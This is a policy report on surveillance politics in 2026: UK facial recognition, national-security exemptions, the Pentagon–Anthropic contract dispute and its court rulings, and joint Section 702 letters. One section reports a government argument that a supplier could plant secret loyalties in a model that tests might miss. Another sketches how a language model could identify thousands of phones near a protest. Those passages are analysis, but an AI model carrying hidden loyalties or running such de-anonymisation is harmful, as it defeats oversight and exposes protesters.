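The court ruled only on whether the rules were clear enough and guarded against arbitrary use, because Thompson and Carlo didn't argue that scanning was disproportionate. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) makes a similar point about the questions this narrow challenge left open. Britain's hotspot rule is much looser than EU law, which wouldn't let police scan a shopping street just because it had a lot of crime.

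In November the government promised a specific law on police facial recognition and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force in extreme cases. It had already announced £11 million to triple the number of vans with live cameras. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), officers would have to believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". In central London that is nearly always true, so the test will restrain police only if the law defines it more tightly. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked how necessity and proportionality would be measured and whether the watchdog would have enough resources.

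Meanwhile, campaigners have gone back to opposing individual deployments. In August, EFF and seven British groups asked Nottinghamshire's police to halt plans to introduce live scanning (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*).

### Why national security keeps its exemption

Even a complete ban on police use would not cover the agencies that a would-be autocrat might find most useful. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which countries outside Europe can join, also lets governments exempt national security activities.

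The EU's rules exempt national security partly because its treaties leave that area to each member state. But governments wrote those treaties, and they would probably have insisted on the exemption anyway. They don't want to disclose what their intelligence agencies can do, and no government wants to give up a tool that a rival may secretly keep. The ministers negotiating the rules also belong to the governments whose agencies want the equipment, which was a large part of why the proposed spyware moratorium failed.

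The AI Act's national-security exemption covers only systems used exclusively for that purpose, so if an intelligence agency lends its face-matching system to police for an ordinary investigation, the ban applies to that use. This would be hard to enforce, because outsiders would have to know about the loan. A leader could also declare a protest movement a threat to national security and have the intelligence agency identify the protesters. European courts could still review such a claim under human-rights law, but probably long after the agency had identified them.

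### What would inspectors look for?

An international ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on missiles. An inspector can count missile silos, but a camera that feeds a face-matching system looks the same as one that only records. The same equipment can also switch between identifying people live and identifying them from recorded footage.

Verification would have to focus on databases and searches. States could first agree on a narrow definition of the banned practice, such as comparing people in public places with a database of more than one person. They would then have to declare every face database and every system that can search one, and keep logs that officials couldn't alter unnoticed. Inspectors would need to visit without warning and compare the logs with arrest files, looking for suspects whose identification the police couldn't otherwise explain. Inspectors could also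 add a volunteer's photograph to a watchlist and check whether an alert appeared when the volunteer walked past the cameras.

Intelligence agencies would have to admit the inspectors too, or a government could move its system to one of them. States would probably resist this condition most. Hungary wouldn't tell one of its own civil liberties groups how fast its software was, and few governments would show a foreign inspector whom their spies were looking for. Even with full access, inspectors could miss a copy of the software running on a few ordinary servers. They would have a better chance of detecting a national camera network, which needs contracts, data connections and many staff.

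The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched in 2025, gives mass surveillance as an example of an AI use that governments could jointly prohibit. Willing states could begin with a treaty that banned biometric scanning at protests and let people sue when police broke the ban. The treaty wouldn't bind China or Russia, but it would give people in the countries that joined a legal claim that didn't depend on the Commission. That claim would be worth little unless their courts remained independent.

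## Why did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic bring them together?

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to use a contract to limit what the American military could do with its models. It refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans, which digital-rights groups had opposed for decades, or for weapons that kill without a human decision. Such weapons worry people who study AI-enabled coups because they could replace soldiers, who can refuse orders. Digital-rights groups, libertarians and employees of rival AI companies all went to court to support Anthropic after the government punished it.

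### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon raised no security concerns about these restrictions. It gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

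That autumn, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, spent the winter exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

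Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

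Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred anyone who does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In a message to employees that The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He had just lost a customer to a competitor, so his opinion isn't good evidence of what the agreement allowed. Microsoft told the California court that OpenAI's deal showed a negotiated settlement with Anthropic was possible too.

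Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They didn't reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits.

### What "all lawful uses" would allow

In a brief filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), another digital-rights group, explained why a promise to obey the law wasn't a sufficient safeguard. Because of the data broker loophole, the military can already buy much of what it would need for mass surveillance, and officials consider the purchases legal.

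The Defense Intelligence Agency has acknowledged buying location data from smartphones in the United States. Its staff need only internal approval to search the data. Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that lets users draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. A company called X-Mode paid developers to put its tracking code in their apps, including popular Muslim prayer and dating apps, then sold the data to military customers. Several Pentagon agencies have also bought internet records that can reveal which websites people visit.

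This location data often comes without names, but AI can supply them. Suppose an analyst buys a month of movements for 50,000 phones that were near a protest. A language model could work out where each phone spends the night, look up who lives there, and choose the resident whose job matches where the phone goes during the day. It could then search for that person's social media posts and summarise their politics. A detective could do this for one phone, but not for 50,000. If the Pentagon is right that buying the data is legal, "all lawful uses" might permit all of this.

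The Pentagon interprets surveillance law in its own favour. Its 2016 intelligence manual classes information that anyone can buy as "publicly available". The Defense Intelligence Agency calls *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's ruling on phone location records, a narrow decision that doesn't address purchased data. The ACLU and CDT also pointed out that government lawyers have secretly approved surveillance before, including the warrantless wiretapping programme that began soon after the September 11 attacks. People who challenge such programmes usually can't prove that they were spied on, and if they find evidence, the government can claim that the case would expose state secrets. A contract that allows all lawful uses therefore lets the executive branch decide, often in secret, what the contract allows.

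Amodei made the same argument during the negotiations, telling the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways existing law doesn't address. Anthropic wanted a limit stricter than the law, and the Pentagon wouldn't accept one from a supplier.

The Pentagon had a reasonable concern about control. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No military would want to depend on a supplier answering the phone during an attack. But Anthropic was offering to relax a restriction that would otherwise have been absolute, and the Pentagon could have solved the problem by accepting Amodei's repeated offers to help it switch to another supplier.

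### What the briefs asked for

Dozens of outsiders filed amicus briefs, in which people who aren't parties to a case advise the court. Retired military officers, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges supported Anthropic. The appeals court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists only one brief for the Pentagon, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. The table compares four of the briefs.

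| Who filed | Main argument | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE, EFF, the Cato Institute and two other groups | The Constitution protects Claude's design and Anthropic's statements about it | A ruling that the designation was unlawful |
| ACLU and CDT | AI makes bought data far more dangerous, and the law doesn't prevent mass surveillance | Suspension of the designation during the case |
| Employees of OpenAI and Google | The two limits are technically sound, and punishing Anthropic would silence other experts | Suspension of the designation during the case |
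| Access Now and three other groups | The military's use of Claude to select targets is already unlawful | No ruling for either side, but attention to civilian deaths |

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026), a free-speech group, joined EFF and Cato, a libertarian think tank, in arguing that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. They also argued that the choices Anthropic's staff make when they train Claude are a form of expression, so forcing the company to remove its safeguards would be like forcing a newspaper to print an article. The groups agreed with Anthropic about surveillance, and cited the experiment in which Lermen and colleagues identified anonymous users of Hacker News.

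The newspaper argument is weaker than the retaliation argument. The dispute was over contract terms, and Anthropic and the Pentagon could have agreed to "all lawful uses" without anyone retraining Claude. The newspaper argument could also cause problems for AI-safety groups, because if training a model is protected speech, companies could challenge a law that requires them to train it safely. FIRE and its partners quoted a legal scholar's warning that courts could see required training principles as compelled speech. Forethought's proposal that governments require AI systems to follow the law might face that objection.

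The ACLU and CDT discussed AI surveillance mainly to show why Anthropic's speech mattered. They didn't ask the judges to declare such surveillance illegal, and even if Anthropic had won completely, the Pentagon would have been free to conduct it with another company's model.

The employees' brief came closest to endorsing Anthropic's position on safety. More than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Some of them worked for a company that had just won the Pentagon as a customer, yet they supported its rival. The signers, writing in a personal capacity, said that today's best systems can't safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting and shouldn't be available for mass surveillance of Americans.

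Access Now refused to support Anthropic. The United States had gone to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, and the military was using Claude. Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights, the Abolitionist Law Center and Tech Justice Law accused the Pentagon and Anthropic of "already jointly committing war crimes", according to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026). They argued that Claude suggests targets too quickly for people to check whether an attack is legal. If so, a ban on fully autonomous weapons does little, because a person who approves hundreds of targets without time to examine them isn't a real safeguard. The groups filed another brief in June, joined by a Dutch research group, according to *Tech and Human Rights Groups File Amicus Brief* (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

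Neither court had to decide whether the war-crimes accusation was true. But the brief shows a division among digital-rights groups. EFF and the ACLU were willing to defend a military contractor when the government punished it for opposing surveillance, while Access Now thought defending Anthropic's limits would mean overlooking what the company had agreed to.

The appeals court docket also lists no brief from the main AI-safety campaign groups: the Future of Life Institute, Encode and ControlAI. The AI-safety argument in these cases came mostly from Anthropic and employees of other AI companies, so the dispute brought digital-rights groups together with AI developers more clearly than with AI-safety campaigners.

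### Could Anthropic sabotage its own model?

The Pentagon had to show more than a contract dispute to justify the designation. In a memo of 2 March, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of Anthropic's limits. The military would then be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

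Anthropic answered that it had no way to do this. Once the company delivers a model, it can't see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or switch it off. To update Claude, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before use. The government didn't dispute these facts. It argued instead that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral and political judgements into a future version before delivering it.

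This second argument deserves more attention from AI-safety groups than the first. It describes something very close to a secret loyalty, and Kwon and colleagues' findings suggest that the Pentagon's tests could miss one.

But the danger applies to every supplier, including those that accept "all lawful uses". A company planning to betray the military would have good reason to sign whatever the Pentagon wanted and avoid attracting attention. Excluding one company for openly objecting to a contract term does little to protect against secret sabotage by another, and leaves the Pentagon with fewer suppliers.

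### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still have won by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

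Much of Lin's evidence came from officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" when he announced its punishment, a day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had increased partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin didn't believe this, because the two limits had been in place for two years without causing concern.

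The officials' later actions also made their fear of sabotage hard to believe. Michael was still trying to reach a contract agreement the day after the formal designation. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and other agencies began using it. Lin thought the Pentagon might have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing the company.

Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, which would have let the company correct the mistaken belief that it could control Claude remotely. The Pentagon had no legal authority to stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The law behind this designation concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she held that Anthropic didn't fit that definition.

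The company didn't win on everything. Lin rejected its claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers, and she didn't decide its broader arguments about discrimination against its views. She also didn't require the Pentagon to accept the two limits, and the Pentagon remains free to choose any AI supplier.

### The appeals court ruling

The Pentagon had made a second designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that companies challenge these decisions directly in the federal appeals court in Washington. That court was more sympathetic to the government from the start.

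In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic might be enough to justify excluding the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen Henderson, described the Pentagon's action as "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

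The court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continuing to use Claude was a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over its models could create such a risk, and held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job. It also found that he hadn't violated the Constitution.

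The two rulings are compatible because they concern different designations under different laws, but the judges disagreed about how much to trust the government. Lin examined whether the officials really feared sabotage. The majority in Washington gave much more weight to the fact that nobody can fully predict what an AI model will do. That is true of every advanced model, so the reasoning could let the Pentagon exclude almost any AI supplier it distrusted.

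On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

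For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. Other AI suppliers have to consider what might happen if they ask for similar limits. Forethought wants governments to write safeguards against coups into their AI contracts, but that will be difficult if a supplier risks exclusion for insisting on them.

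### Should a company decide?

Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, they would have been hard to enforce. Anthropic had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. It could have learned of a violation only from a leak or an honest official. Being unable to monitor the Pentagon helped Anthropic answer the accusation of sabotage, but it also made the company's promise to prevent surveillance much weaker.

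The limits were also narrow. They protected Americans from mass surveillance but allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. The ACLU and CDT cited a report in *The New York Times* that Anthropic hadn't objected to its models being used on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. This information may include Americans' messages collected under Section 702. An agency could therefore have used Claude to search some of the material that digital-rights groups most want to protect, without necessarily breaking the contract.

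Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons may also be temporary, because Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Campaigners who oppose facial recognition because of its errors would likewise lose their argument if it became accurate. A perfectly reliable robot army would be more useful to someone planning a coup, so people worried about power grabs need an argument that doesn't depend on the technology failing.

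Hegseth raised a more basic objection to letting a company set the rules, saying that "unelected tech executives" shouldn't determine the future of the armed forces. In a statement published by the Center for Constitutional Rights, Michael De Dora of Access Now said that neither a company nor the Pentagon gets to define for itself what counts as safe or lawful use of AI in targeting.

Forethought's work partly supports this objection, since it covers threats from AI executives as well as presidents. A chief executive who could approve or block individual military operations would have an alarming amount of power. But a fixed limit agreed in advance is much less dangerous, because it doesn't let the company direct the army or choose which operations to allow. The government can also reject the terms and hire another supplier, so a company can't use a contract to rule. This also means the contract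 won't protect the public if another supplier will accept fewer limits.

Digital-rights groups could therefore defend Anthropic without wanting it to write surveillance policy or accepting the rest of the AI-safety agenda. In March, EFF supported the company's right to refuse the Pentagon. Three months later, an EFF analyst asked Congress not to require government permission to release AI models.

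The ACLU praised Anthropic for speaking out but said Congress also had to act. The ACLU and CDT both support the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would close the data broker loophole. Unlike Anthropic's contract, the act would apply whichever company's model the Pentagon used, and a new chief executive couldn't bargain it away. However, it wouldn't address autonomous weapons.

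## What have the two camps signed together?

On 19 March 2026, almost three weeks after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, 133 organisations asked congressional leaders not to renew Section 702 unless they also closed the data broker loophole. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI, an American group that warns the public about the dangers of advanced AI, as well as the ACLU, EPIC and Access Now. Other joint letters and declarations from 2026 have fewer of the main groups from one camp as signatories, or their demands on surveillance are much more limited.

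### One demand, 133 signers

Demand Progress and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) convened the signers, according to Demand Progress' *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress to Oppose* (2026). The signers wanted agencies to get court approval before buying any data they would need a court order to seize. *The New York Times* had just reported that the Pentagon was requiring AI companies to allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, including location and web browsing records. The signers warned in Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026) that the Pentagon seemed "a mere contract dispute away" from using AI to make such purchases far more invasive.

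People with very different worries about AI can accept that argument. Nothing in the letter concerns superintelligence or coups, so a group could sign it without adopting the other camp's agenda.

Closing the loophole mostly means amending a different law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. The signers tied the change to Section 702 because the two laws share technical definitions and because Congress had to decide on Section 702 by a deadline. They could also cite Montana, whose legislature voted unanimously in 2025 to close the loophole for state agencies.

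A week earlier, about 90 groups, including the ACLU, EFF, EPIC and Access Now, had sent Democratic leaders a longer list of demands in a letter, Free Press' *Reauthorization of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026). No AI-safety group signed it. The signers wanted a warrant rule for backdoor searches as well as an end to the data purchases. They also wanted Congress to undo a 2024 change that broadened the definition of the companies that must help with Section 702 surveillance. Congress had deliberately worded that change vaguely to hide the one type of business the government needed to reach, which is still secret. The signers feared that the wording could cover almost any business, including a landlord who leases offices to a newspaper and runs the building's internet connection.

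Their fourth demand concerned the surveillance court, which usually hears only from the government. Independent lawyers can argue for privacy there, but the court leaves them out of many important cases and they can't see all the material they need. The Senate voted 77 to 19 in 2020 to give these lawyers a larger role.

### Who signed the letters asking for warrants?

If Congress adopted only the data broker rule, an FBI agent could still read Dana's email to the engineer in Istanbul without a warrant. The signers of six letters from March to August 2026 also asked for a warrant rule, and neither the Future of Life Institute nor Encode was among them. This doesn't show that either group opposes a warrant rule.

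The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) published one of these letters, dated 24 April, with 38 signers, none of them an AI-safety group. The letter contains some of the best evidence for involving judges. After Congress tightened the rules for searches in 2024, the FBI kept using a filter tool that let analysts see messages between a foreign target and Americans. The bureau didn't log or count these as searches for Americans, so nobody could audit them. It has since switched the tool off, but similar problems turned up at other intelligence agencies. The FBI's falling search totals, which are the best evidence against a warrant rule, may therefore be too low.

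The Alliance for Secure AI, the ACLU, EFF, EPIC and Access Now were among the nearly 80 signers of a letter dated 1 June. The letter, EPIC's *45-day Extension of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026), repeated all four demands from 12 March. The signers accepted exceptions to the warrant rule for emergencies, consent and some cybersecurity searches. The cybersecurity exception could cover an FBI search for information about an American company that foreign hackers are about to attack.

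Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) signed a shorter letter on 18 June, six days after Section 702 lapsed. ARI campaigns on AI policy in general, so it fits the AI-safety camp less neatly than the Future of Life Institute does. The other signers included the Consumer Federation of America (2026), EPIC and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). The signers asked the leaders of two House committees for a warrant rule and an end to the data purchases, and cited Lermen and colleagues' experiment in identifying anonymous internet users.

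The House letter has 14 signers. *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI*, ARI's announcement by Rocco, also gives the number as 14 but lists 15 groups. The extra group is the National Hispanic Media Coalition, which may have signed only the Senate letter that the announcement also covers.

Two later letters have no AI-safety signers. On 29 July, 29 groups responded to concerns about Jay Clayton's confirmation as director of national intelligence. In Demand Progress' *Congress Must Enact Meaningful Section 702 Safeguards Regardless of Who Serves as* (2026), they argued that Congress should require warrants even if his record were spotless. People worried about power grabs should want this kind of rule.

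The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and 19 other groups wrote again on 18 August, describing themselves as advocates for civil rights and marginalised communities. They argued that Section 702 affects immigrants more than other Americans, because immigrants are more likely to write to friends and family abroad. They cited Xiaoxing Xi, an Asian-American academic whom FBI agents arrested at his home while holding his wife and daughters at gunpoint. The government had allegedly searched the Section 702 database for his messages. The Justice Department later dropped the case.

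Two days after that letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made its own case for a warrant rule in *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). In it, the policy analyst Allie Maloney answered the officials' argument that searching lawfully collected messages is not a new intrusion. She compared such searches to the phone search in *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to search a phone even after lawfully seizing it. A federal judge in New York had made the same comparison in ruling that searching the Section 702 database for an American requires a warrant.

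Maloney also argued that when agents have good reason to think an American is involved in a threat, they can probably satisfy a judge. That is reasonable for suspects, but it doesn't help with an official whom a foreign spy is befriending. She had a better reply in the federal privacy oversight board's 2023 finding that agencies had not shown warrantless searches for Americans to be nearly as valuable as the programme as a whole.

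### Asking Congress about the Pentagon

In late February, before the Pentagon's deadline in the Anthropic dispute, the Alliance for Secure AI had already sent a joint letter to congressional committees with Common Cause, which campaigns for democratic reform, and Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian youth organisation. The letter, which appears in Common Cause's *Pete Hegseth vs. Anthropic*, called for Hegseth to testify about what he was demanding from AI companies, and for the Pentagon and the companies to hand over their contract terms and legal analysis.

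Third, they asked for regular reports to Congress on which AI capabilities the Pentagon had deployed in classified systems, what rules governed them, and how the Pentagon ensured their use was lawful. Of all the requests in these letters, this one probably does the most to address both camps' fears, because Congress can't object to mass surveillance, or to weapons that answer only to the president, if it doesn't know they exist. But only three organisations signed the letter, and none was a major digital-rights group.

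They also overstated one argument. They wrote that a Pentagon directive had long required "meaningful human control" over lethal force, and that Anthropic was therefore only asking the Pentagon to obey its own rules. The directive actually requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves the Pentagon much more freedom to decide how closely a person must supervise a weapon.

In early March, more than 30 former defence officials and technology policy specialists asked Congress to investigate Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, according to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026). The letter, which appears in Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic*, was signed by ARI's president, Brad Carson, CDT's chief executive, Alexandra Givens, and Michael Hayden, who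 was running the NSA when it began wiretapping without warrants after the September 11 attacks. The signatories also wanted a law on how the government may use AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Washington Technology's *Private sector, former military leaders urge Congress intervene in Pentagon-Anthropic dispute* (2026). Leaving the content of that law to Congress may have made it easier for a former NSA director and a privacy advocate to sign the same letter.

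### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute's own coalition is much broader than the two camps. In January 2026 it gathered faith groups, unions, conservatives and progressives in New Orleans to approve 33 principles, which it published on 4 March. Individual supporters include Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*).

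Encode, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI signed the declaration as organisations. So did Common Cause and Demand Progress Education Fund, the charity linked to Demand Progress. As of May, the ACLU, EFF, EPIC and Access Now were not on the list of organisations. Their absence doesn't show that they refused, because they may never have considered signing. Two prominent privacy advocates did endorse the declaration: Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, and Marc Rotenberg, a former head of EPIC who now runs another group.

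Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has a section on concentrated power, but most of it concerns companies. The signers oppose AI monopolies and government bailouts of AI companies. They also want to prevent "societal lock-in", in which AI irreversibly limits people's control over their future. This is close to entrenchment. Elsewhere they agree that AI must not restrict free speech, religious practice or association, and that people should be able to see, correct and delete their personal data.

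Suppose an agency buys a woman's location history and a language model infers which mosque she attends. The rules in the Section 702 letters would have required the agency to get a court's approval for the data. The declaration contains no warrant rule and no ban on state surveillance. Its data rights do cover "derived inferences", so in principle she could have the agency delete both the inference and the location records. But she would first have to learn that the inference existed, and the principles don't specify whether these rights apply to intelligence agencies.

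The declaration covers much more than privacy. It includes criminal penalties for some AI executives and a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. However, the signers agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so they could still oppose a particular bill.

### International appeals

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, is even less specific about surveillance. Its signers want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. The appeal warns of "systematic human rights violations" but doesn't mention surveillance. Mass surveillance appears only as an example in the accompanying questions and answers, where the organisers say they aren't endorsing any particular red line.

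They have since held six workshops in five countries. The participants repeatedly raised the same six dangers, which included weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI and harm to children, but not mass surveillance.

More than 90 organisations have signed, including Encode, PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety. Paradigm Initiative, an African digital-rights group, has signed, but the ACLU, EFF, EPIC, Access Now and EDRi haven't. Several Chinese organisations have also signed, including the AI developer Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Signing doesn't commit them to oppose mass surveillance in China or anywhere else.

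Individuals have been somewhat more direct. In March 2026, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both warn of catastrophic risk, signed *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) from The Elders, a group of former political leaders. Other signers included Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's present harms, and the journalist Maria Ressa. They agreed that AI was already "enabling mass surveillance" and wanted AI safety to include social and political effects, but they didn't propose a specific limit on surveillance.

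### Demands and signers compared

The table counts the ACLU, CDT, EFF, EPIC and Access Now as digital-rights groups and ARI as an AI-safety group. It leaves out the letter from former officials because they signed it as individuals.

| Text | Demand on surveillance | AI-safety signers | Digital-rights signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call, September 2025 | None; a ban on mass surveillance is only an example | Encode, PauseAI, Center for AI Safety and others | None of the five |
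| Letter on the Pentagon, February 2026 | Testimony, documents and regular reports to Congress | Alliance for Secure AI | None of the five |
| Pro-Human Declaration, 4 March | General rights to liberty and privacy | Future of Life Institute, Encode, ControlAI, Alliance for Secure AI and others | None of the five |
| Section 702 letter, 12 March | Warrant rule, data broker rule and two other reforms | None | ACLU, EFF, EPIC, Access Now |
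| Section 702 letter, 19 March | Data broker rule | Future of Life Institute, Encode, Alliance for Secure AI | ACLU, CDT, EPIC, Access Now |
| Section 702 letter, 24 April | Warrant rule and data broker rule | None | ACLU, CDT, EPIC, Access Now |
| Section 702 letter, 1 June | Same four reforms as on 12 March | Alliance for Secure AI | All five |
| Section 702 letter, 18 June | Warrant rule and data broker rule | ARI | CDT, EPIC |
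| Section 702 letter, 29 July | Warrant rule and data broker rule | None | All five |
| Section 702 letter, 18 August | Warrant rule and data broker rule | None | ACLU, CDT, EPIC, Access Now |

AI-safety groups signed three of the seven Section 702 letters, and the Alliance for Secure AI is the only one that signed more than one letter. EFF and the Future of Life Institute never signed the same text. The two texts with the most AI-safety signers, the declaration and the Global Call, are also the least demanding of governments that spy on their own people. The specific demands all come from the digital-rights camp's existing agenda. None of the Section 702 letters includes any of Forethought's safeguards against coups, such as audits for secret loyalties.

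### What the polls asked

The groups often tell Congress that the public agrees with them. The polls they cite support this, but all of them come from organisations that campaign on the issue, and the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) surveyed 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March. When asked whether decisions about lethal force in war "should involve meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI, 75% agreed and 11% disagreed. The next question asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide by themselves to kill someone in war, "without a human making the final decision"; 57% were opposed and 29% in favour. Some people evidently want human judgement involved but would still let a machine make the final decision. ARI reported the 75% figure in its press release, *Three-Quarters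 of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco), together with a finding that 76% were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance of Americans. People with that concern may not support a particular law against surveillance.

The polling on data brokers is more useful because respondents were asked about an actual rule. In a YouGov poll that Demand Progress Education Fund published, 80% of Americans thought agencies should need a warrant to buy "location information, internet records, and other sensitive data" from brokers, and 76% wanted agencies to get a warrant before a backdoor search. The questions don't seem to have mentioned any drawbacks, such as slower investigations, and support might be lower if they had.

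Demand Progress also commissioned a survey from Data for Progress (2026), a progressive polling firm, which questioned 1,251 likely voters on the same days as ARI's poll. Only 12% wanted Congress to renew the surveillance law without reforms, while 37% would renew it only with significant reforms and another 37% wouldn't renew it at all. Most respondents opposed renewal without reforms, but fewer than half chose what the letters request. On the Pentagon dispute, Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reported that a narrow majority, 53%, said the government shouldn't be able to compel AI companies to give it unrestricted access for military operations.

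The Future of Life Institute's poll provides the weakest evidence about surveillance. In February the institute asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two visions of AI. One combined human control, limits on concentrated power, protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountability for companies. The other combined fast progress with few heavy rules. Voters preferred the first by 80% to 10% (*Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI*, 2026). But somebody who cared only about protecting children would have chosen it, and the institute's summary doesn't include a separate result for government surveillance.

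### Did the signatures bring staff, money or votes?

Groups that already worked on surveillance did most of the visible staff work on the Section 702 letters. Demand Progress and POGO convened the 133 signers, and CDT handled questions about the April letter. The main exception is ARI, which publicised the June letters and had an analyst write about the law.

Funding between the two camps is harder to trace than joint signatures, and none of the letters or announcements mentions an AI-safety group funding a digital-rights campaign. The Future of Life Institute announced in early 2026 that it would spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin describes the campaign as being about AI's effects on ordinary Americans and doesn't mention surveillance law.

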